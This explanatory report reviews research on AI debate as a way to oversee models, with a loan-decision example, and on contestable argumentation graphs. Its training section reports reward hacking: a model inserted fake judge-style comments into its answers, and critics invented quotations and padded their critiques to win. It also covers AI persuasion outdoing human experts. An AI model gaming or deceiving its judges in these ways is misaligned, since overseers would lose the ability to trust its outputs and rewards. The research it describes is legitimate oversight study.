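| Read a debate, then judged a related pair (89 people) | 50.6% | 58.4% (could be chance) |
| Read debates, majority vote of three (72 groups) | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Read debates, vote of three weighted by confidence (72 groups) | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The main result is based on 92 people, not 507. Debate moved 19 of them from a wrong answer to a right one and 4 from a right answer to a wrong one. If those 23 had switched regardless of the truth, only about 13 or 14 would have moved to the right answer, because more people started out wrong than right.

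Guessing would get half the questions right, so the final accuracy of 57.6% is less impressive. If 92 people tossed coins, they would do at least as well about 9% of the time. The starting figure doesn't show what the public knows, because the researchers deliberately recruited similar numbers of people with right and wrong beliefs about each technology. Debate corrected some mistaken people, but it didn't make this group reliable.

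Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with 58 to 68 after debate. The nine-point gap in final accuracy between the two groups could be due to chance, though the debate group started with lower accuracy and improved.

Weighted voting had the highest accuracy, but the researchers formed the groups afterwards from people who had read the same debate and answered alone, including some of the 92. Weighted voting was right in 47 of the 72 groups and simple majority voting in 45, so the weights made almost no difference. When people actually discussed a debate in small groups, the discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after. A bank that wants two or three officers to judge a disputed loan could have them record their views separately and then combine those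 views.

People who were more confident after a debate were right more often. Of everyone who judged the statement they had read about, 61.3% were right, compared with 75.0% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or higher. Only about a quarter of the answers reached that level, so the bank would need another way to settle the rest.

The results for model judges were mixed:

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
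|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% (could be chance) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% (could be chance) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% (could be chance) |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% (could be chance) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Despite what the study's title might suggest, every model in the table except Gemma, which is very small, was far more accurate after the debates than the people were. The models probably knew many of the facts from their training, so they had little to learn from a debate and could still be misled by it. Carro and colleagues also prompted models to start with either a true or a false belief about each technology. Across both kinds of belief, debate improved Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1%. When it started with a false belief, its accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, so it was still wrong about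 four times out of five. GPT-4o also improved overall, but GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash changed little.

Panels of seven model judges were not significantly more accurate than panels of three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach agreement, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. But in panels of seven judges drawn from different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those judges also had different invented backgrounds, so the study can't show which kind of variety mattered.

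Carro and colleagues compare their findings with those of Rahman and colleagues (2025), who had people with mainstream or sceptical views judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Debate helped those participants too, but less. People hold stronger opinions on those subjects than on 3D-printed organs, and the participants were also more accurate at the start, so either difference could explain the smaller gains. A loan officer with long experience of one industry may be more like the people in the earlier study.

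### When a critic helps a judge

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a model acting as judge. They used programming problems and visual puzzles whose answers they could check automatically. A strong model proposed a solution, and the same model, acting as critic, could agree or disagree with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. In the consultancy version, the judge saw the solution and the strong model's defence of it, but there was no critic.

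They scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. They also reviewed the judges' correct verdicts to see how often a judge had worked through the problem itself.

| Debater and judge | Gain from debate (points) | Judge did its own checking: consultancy | Judge did its own checking: debate |
|---|---|---|---|
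| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, code | 1.4 (could be chance) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67% | 53% |

(With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first row was only 7.3 points.)

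Debate helped in three of the five pairs, mostly by stopping judges from approving wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own once a critic was present and tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead.

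Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the researchers say they can't fully separate these two conditions from general ability. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a later version of their findings, adds mathematics problems and describes the condition as a minimum level of ability in the judge. Both versions suggest that a bank test the critic and the judge on past cases with known errors before relying on them.

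The critic's opening statement provided nearly all the benefit. In 94% to 99% of cases, judges who read only the openings reached the same verdict as those who read the full debate. Replacing the critic with a second consultant did not match this benefit, at least on the programming problems. A bank could therefore start with one independent critique of each recommendation, which is much cheaper than several rounds. The critic should be free to agree, so that it doesn't raise the hollow objections described earlier.

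### Training models by debate

Debate may be more useful for training, where a model receives thousands of rewards from a judge and can learn to fool it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), an early attempt, trained models to debate questions about stories that the judge could not read. Each model had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

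Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested debate as a remedy for reward hacking, in which a model learns to please its judge without doing the task better. They trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In ordinary training, the judge read each solution eight times, and the solver's reward was the share of favourable verdicts. In debate training, the same model also played a critic, whose reward was the share of unfavourable verdicts. If six of eight verdicts favoured the solution, the solver got 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

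In ordinary training, the rewards kept rising while the solutions got worse. The model learned to include comments in its solutions that were made to look as if the judge or critic had written them. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Debate kept the judge accurate for much longer. At its best, the model solved 74.7% of new problems after debate training, compared with 72.6% after ordinary training and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded it directly for correct answers. The two-point gain over ordinary training is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more because a developer who can't check the answers doesn't know when to stop training.

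But the critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for length. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that training by debate will normally lead players to exploit the judge unless the developers restrict them.

The critic's prompt had little effect on how it behaved after training. One prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and raise only serious flaws, while another told it to make the strongest case against the solution. Both versions learned to attack every solution, because the critic earned a reward only when a solution was rejected. Reward also overrode the solver's prompt, though with a better result. The researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, and it learned to solve the problems instead.

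Another experiment used a judge that could not reason step by step and had to answer in under 50 words. The critic then often invented quotations from the solution, and the judge believed them. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the judge's weakness, but the solver resorted to capital letters and accusations. Rewarding the critic for convincing the judge of the truth worked slowly, even though other training showed the critic could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

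Wells and colleagues (2026), whose work Kenton and colleagues discuss, ran a similar experiment with less capable models and easier problems. The solutions also improved, but the critic learned to win with baseless objections, and reward hacking got worse. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model could already solve most of the problems before training, which they think led the researchers to limit the length of its reasoning. They leave open whether debate would help with tasks that have no definite answer, such as lending decisions.

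### Persuasion and the judge's weaknesses

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. AI systems were more persuasive than world championship debaters, even when the human experts chose their issues, did research in advance and could win £1,000. The systems were also about three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. An AI with this ability could presumably persuade a loan officer to make a bad decision.

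Supporters of debate can reply that the opponent is equally persuasive, so the two AIs' persuasive skill cancels out and the better case wins. In the October experiment's consultancy group, a single persuasive AI raised people's confidence but not their accuracy, which fits this reply. Hackenburg and colleagues tested one persuader at a time, so their results don't show what happens when two disagree.

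The reply fails if the judge has a weakness that favours one side. Both AIs may be equally good at writing long critiques, but only the critic benefits if the judge prefers long critiques. Irving and colleagues had a similar worry about people, who tend to rate arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion. If a loan officer is convinced that restaurants never repay, an AI arguing against a restaurant's loan has an easier job than an equally skilled AI arguing for it.

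Voudouris and colleagues (2026) examine this problem in theory. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and a varied jury might reduce the risk. Copies of one model make a poor jury because a majority that shares a false belief will outvote the rest. Similarly, if both debaters run on one model that misunderstands guarantees, neither will raise the point. A bank could use models from different suppliers, although these may still share some errors.

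Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to how quickly it supplies large amounts of information. After coaching, human experts could match an AI that was limited to human writing speed and length. The bank could therefore limit each statement to about 100 words and let the officer set the pace. It could also run the quotation check described earlier on both AIs' statements before the officer reads them.

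## Taking in a challenge and revising the decision

The bank has offered the firm half the loan it wanted, with a guarantee. The firm replies that its revenue fell because it closed for two months to refurbish its premises. Whatever right of appeal the law gives the firm, the bank needs a procedure for either revising the graph in response or rejecting the reply for a stated reason.

### From a reply to a new result

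1. **Record the challenge.** The bank stores the firm's own words and documents before anyone rephrases them.
2. **Locate what it attacks.** The firm accepts that revenue fell by 30%. It denies that the fall says much about repayment, so its reply attacks the revenue argument wherever that argument appears.
3. **Admit or refuse it.** The officer asks for evidence, such as the builder's invoice and the monthly takings. If the officer admits the reply, someone gives it a base score. If not, the officer tells the firm what is missing.
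4. **Recompute.** A program applies the same semantics to the edited graph. A model shouldn't do this step, since models often ignore edits to their own reasons.
5. **Report what changed.** The firm receives the old and new strengths and learns which edit made the difference. When several edits arrive together, a method from Kampik and Čyras, in *Explaining Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation*, can trace a change in the ranking to particular arguments.

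*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sets out detailed rules about who may edit what. In this system, an expert and a language model build arguments in Toulmin's format from a set of documents. The expert performs 12 of the 13 permitted operations. The model performs only the other one, recording a proposal, which enters the graph when the expert accepts it. Each operation also has a condition. For example, a rebuttal may attack a claim, its evidence or its warrant. The system ignores any edit that breaks the rules.

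The system keeps the arguments it extracted from the documents in a separate layer that nobody can change. All edits go into a working graph, which anyone can compare with the original. A bank could easily copy this, and it could also copy the labels "confirmed", "questioned" and "rejected", which let an officer mark a doubtful argument without deleting it.

A user can also temporarily set an item aside to see what depends on it. In one of the group's scenarios, a lawyer defends the US Air Force against a claim that its failure to report a man's criminal record led to a mass shooting. When the lawyer sets aside one inspector's report, half the evidence supporting the claim disappears. A loan officer could do the same with a set of accounts that the firm disputes.

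After an edit, GroundWork marks any earlier summary as out of date, but a model writes the new judgement, so no fixed rule determines how the edit affects the conclusion. Vink and colleagues tested the system with only four experts, whom they recruited through their own professional networks.

### Five kinds of edit

| Edit | Example from the firm |
|---|---|
| New argument | The refurbishment explains the fall in revenue |
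| Changed base score | The fall deserves 0.5 and not 0.8 |
| Changed link weight | The fall is real but matters less to a firm with signed orders |
| Corrected fact | Revenue fell by 13%, not 30% |
| New option | The bank could lend a smaller sum against the orders |

A corrected fact is usually the easiest edit to verify, and it can have the largest effect. Suppose the bank uses reusable arguments, as ArgEval does, and the revenue argument applies only when revenue has fallen by more than 20%. Correcting the recorded fall to 13% would remove the argument from all three graphs, and the full loan would rank highest, at 0.85.

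A new option needs its own graph, with arguments for and against it. If the bank entered the smaller loan with one supporter of strength 0.8 and no attackers, the loan would score 0.90 and rank above every other option, perhaps only because nobody had yet looked for objections.

*Contestability in Edge-Weighted Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2026) treats a base score as the prior belief in an argument and a link weight as the argument's relevance to the point at issue. In its example of a film recommender, the argument about Ben Affleck supports the acting in *The Town* and attacks the writing. Changing the argument's base score would affect both, so a user who disagrees only about the acting should change the weight of the link to the acting.

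*ArgLLM-App* lets users make two of these edits. A slider changes the base score of any argument below the claim, and a button beside each argument adds a supporter or an attacker. Users can also type an objection into a chat window, and the program turns it into an argument and attaches it where it seems relevant. The program then recomputes the result.

The app is a prototype that handles one yes-or-no decision and one user at a time, and its developers report no user study. It also has no step for admitting or refusing a challenge, so anyone who moves the slider gets a new answer. Users can choose between three semantics before they start. This freedom is useful for exploring an argument, but a bank would have to lock most of these controls, because otherwise an officer could try each semantics until their preferred option won.

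### Recomputing the loan

Suppose an officer admits the refurbishment reply and gives it a base score of 0.6. Under DF-QuAD, the reply reduces the strength of the revenue argument from 0.8 to `0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.32`. The payments and orders still support the full loan with a combined strength of 0.7, so the full loan rises to `0.5 + 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.32) = 0.69`. Refusal falls to 0.31. If offering half the loan stays at 0.65, the full loan has the highest strength.

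But the score for half the loan should rise from 0.65. The fall in revenue also counts against that option, with a score of 0.3, and the refurbishment explains the fall just as well. Attaching the reply reduces that 0.3 to 0.12, which raises the score for half the loan to 0.74.

| Where the officer enters the reply | Full loan | Half the loan | Refusal | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.55 | Half the loan |
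| Full loan only | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.55 | Full loan |
| Full loan and refusal | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.31 | Full loan |
| All three options | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.31 | Half the loan |

The second and third rows are inconsistent because the refurbishment counts as a good explanation of the fall under some options and as no explanation under others. An officer who attached the reply only where the firm complained would produce the second row, and the firm would get the full loan because of a clerical error.

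Link weights can prevent this. The bank can enter the fall in revenue once, with a base score of 1.0 because the accounts prove it, and link it to the full loan and to refusal with a weight of 0.8 and to half the loan with a weight of 0.3. The officer then attaches the reply once. This lowers the argument's strength from 1.0 to 0.4, so it contributes 0.32 through each of the first two links and 0.12 through the third, and the program calculates the last row automatically.

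The score matters as much as the placement, so whoever scores the challenge largely decides its outcome. With the entries in the third row, a reply scored 0.5 would leave the full loan and half the loan tied at 0.65, while a reply scored 0.6 would win. With consistent entries, the reply would need a score above 0.8 to win.

Some scores have a basis outside the scorer's opinion. Two months are a sixth of a year, so if the firm's sales are steady, the closure cost it about 17% of its annual revenue. That is a little over half of the 30% fall, so a score of 0.6 is reasonable and 0.9 is hard to defend. But if the monthly takings show that the firm earns much of its income in the two months it was closed, the refurbishment might explain the whole fall.

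The firm may also be attacking the wrong argument. The graph for half the loan leaves out the payment record and the orders. Once the bank adds them, half the loan beats the full loan by 0.94 to 0.85 even if the revenue argument is removed, because it has all the same supporters and a guarantor as well. To have the full loan recommended, the firm needs an argument against half the loan. It might show that half the money wouldn't pay for the materials it needs to fill its orders. With a score of 0.5, and with the refurbishment reply in place, that argument would lower half the loan to 0.66, just below the full loan's 0.69.

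### What the contestability properties guarantee

Freedman and colleagues prove two properties that protect a challenger from perverse results. They call an argument "pro" if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, and "con" if the number is odd. The refurbishment reply attacks the revenue argument, which attacks the full loan, so the path has two attacks and the reply is a pro argument for the full loan.

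- **Base score contestability:** raising the score of a pro argument never lowers the claim's strength, and raising the score of a con argument never increases it.
- **Argument relation contestability:** adding a pro argument never lowers the claim's strength, and adding a con argument never increases it.

DF-QuAD has both properties in any tree-shaped graph, whatever its size. This is an advantage over asking a chatbot to reconsider, because a good objection could make the chatbot's answer worse.

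The guarantee covers only the direction of the change, and only one graph at a time. In the last row of the table, the full loan rises and refusal falls, as the properties require, but the firm still doesn't get what it asked for. The properties also hold whether or not the reply is true. An invented refurbishment would raise the full loan by as much as a real one, so keeping false replies out depends on the officer's decision about what to admit.

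### Working back from the outcome

A challenger could also start from the desired result and ask what would have to change. Yin and colleagues posed this problem in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (2025) and developed their answer in the 2026 paper. Given a target strength for one argument, they look for link weights that produce it:

1. Find the highest and lowest strengths that any weights could produce. Under the usual semantics, every value in between is reachable too.
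2. Change each weight by a tiny amount and measure how much the strength moves.
3. Adjust all the weights in the helpful direction, changing the most influential ones most and keeping each between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat until the strength is within 0.01 of the target.

In the original graph for the full loan, every link has a weight of 1 and the possible strengths run from 0.10 to 0.85. The revenue link has the most influence. A small increase in its weight lowers the full loan's strength by 0.40 times that increase, while the same change to the payments or orders link raises it by 0.15 or 0.10 times the increase. Those two links are already at their maximum weight, so the search can raise the loan's strength only by reducing the weight of the revenue link. Reducing it to 0.475 brings the full loan's strength to 0.66.

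Yin and colleagues tested the search on randomly generated graphs, 100 of each size and type. They set each target halfway between the lowest and highest possible strengths, so a solution always existed, and the search reached the target every time. For graphs resembling recommender systems, with up to 100 arguments, it took less than 1.5 seconds on average. There are usually many solutions, and the researchers did not ask users which ones seemed acceptable.

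The method suits film recommendations because viewers know best how much acting matters to them, but a firm can't decide how much its bad year should matter to a lender. In the loan case, the search finds a number that would produce the desired result but gives no reason to adopt it. An officer who wanted to help a friend could use the search to find the smallest change that would get the loan approved. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their method could "covertly steer outcomes" and call for ways to track and expose such changes.

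Kampik, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation*, address a closely related problem that is nearer to the bank's. They look for changes in base scores that would reorder the options, preferring smaller total changes. They also let someone specify in advance which arguments can change. A bank could allow changes to the revenue argument but keep the payment record fixed.

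If the bank has entered the fall in revenue only once, as described above, the score for that argument has to drop from 1.0 to below 0.2 before the full loan scores higher than half the loan. The bank can therefore ask the firm for evidence that explains more than four-fifths of the fall, though the firm still has to supply a reason. With the corrected graph for half the loan, no score for the revenue argument would be low enough to change the result, and the bank should tell the firm so before the firm spends money on an accountant.

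### Changing one case or every later case

So far the reply changes only this firm's graph, which makes it a local challenge. If the bank builds a new graph for each applicant, the next firm that closes for refurbishment will have to make the same argument.

A bank with reusable graphs can apply the change to other cases. Dejl and colleagues call a method globally contestable if challenging its result in one case can improve its results in others. In ArgEval, users can edit the list of options, the stored arguments and their scores, and the definitions of the facts that a model extracts from each case. They can also correct a fact for a single case.

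The group demonstrated this by correcting the two errors described earlier, which had led ArgEval to rank surgery and the longer course of radiotherapy above a suitable drug for an elderly patient with a tumour in the thalamus:

- They slightly raised the scores of the arguments against the longer radiotherapy and lowered the scores of those for it, until the treatment fell just below 0.5.
- They clarified the definitions of two facts relevant to surgery, so that the model would recognise when a tumour's position ruled it out.

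| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scores matching the specialist's labels | 80.1% | 87.8% |
| Ranking of treatments (1 is perfect) | 0.965 | 0.978 |

About 250 more of the 3,240 scores matched their labels. The effect may be this large partly because the invented patients are very similar. A third of them have a tumour in the thalamus, so a clearer definition could correct the surgery score for as many as 120 patients at once. Real loan applicants vary far more, so a single correction would probably affect fewer of them.

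The researchers made the edits themselves, and no doctor or patient used the system. They deliberately chose a version of ArgEval with moderate performance, which left plenty of room for improvement. After the edits, it matched only about three more labels than the same model scoring treatments directly. The published figures show only the net gain, so some scores may have become worse.

The researchers also knew the right answer before they started, and they adjusted the radiotherapy scores until the system produced it. A bank reviewing a disputed loan does not know the right answer in advance. The study shows that a few edits to shared reasons can correct many decisions, but not that people can find the right edits when they disagree about the correct decision.

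The form of a global edit also affects which other firms benefit. The bank could store the refurbishment reply as a new argument that applies only to firms with a documented temporary closure. If it instead lowered the stored score of the revenue argument, firms whose customers had left would benefit too. For one of those firms with an otherwise identical file, refusal would drop from 0.55 to 0.31 with no temporary closure to justify the change.

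### Protecting the procedure

The bank should refuse replies without evidence and merge those that repeat a point. If it admitted every reply and gave the unsupported ones a very low score, a firm could game the decision by submitting many of them. Under DF-QuAD, seven replies scored 0.1 each would together count for nearly as much as the refurbishment, and a firm can generate them with a language model in a minute.

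Officers can also manipulate the procedure by choosing the score that gives the result they want. To guard against this, the bank can have two people score each reply independently, without seeing the options' strengths. If the recommendation depends on whose score the bank uses, a senior officer should decide.

**Unequal skill.** A firm with an accountant will probably present the refurbishment better than one without, and may get a higher score for the same facts. The bank can make skill matter less by asking every firm with a large fall in revenue whether something unusual caused it, and requesting the same documents from each. When one firm's challenge succeeds, the bank can ask firms it recently refused the same question.

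**A global edit can spoil other cases.** Software developers check for this kind of problem with regression tests, which rerun old cases after every change. A bank could keep a set of past applications on which senior officers agree and rerun them before it accepts a global edit. If 300 randomly chosen applications show no harmful change, the bank can be about 95% confident that the edit harms fewer than 1% of similar cases. The bank could also show people the effect of an edit while they are making it. In *Editable XAI* (2026), 14 participants could consult an accuracy indicator as they edited a model's rules.

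Even edits that pass this test can make the bank too lenient over time. Applicants who challenge a decision nearly always want more money, so their successful challenges mostly weaken the arguments against lending. The bank also needs someone to argue against lending, such as an auditor who studies failed loans and proposes arguments that the graphs lacked.

**Missing records.** A log of edits makes all of this open to inspection. For the firm's reply, it might read:

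| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Challenge | "Revenue fell because we closed for two months to refurbish" |
| Target | The revenue argument, under all three options |
| Evidence | Builder's invoice and monthly takings |
| Decision | Admitted, because the closure explains just over half of the fall |
| Score | 0.6, from two officers who had not seen the options' strengths |
| Effect | Full loan 0.45 to 0.69, half the loan 0.65 to 0.74, refusal 0.55 to 0.31 |
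| Recommendation | Still half the loan with a guarantee |
| Scope | This case only, with a proposal to store an argument about temporary closures |

The log should also include refused challenges so that an auditor can check whether the bank admits the same kind of reply from some firms and refuses it from others.
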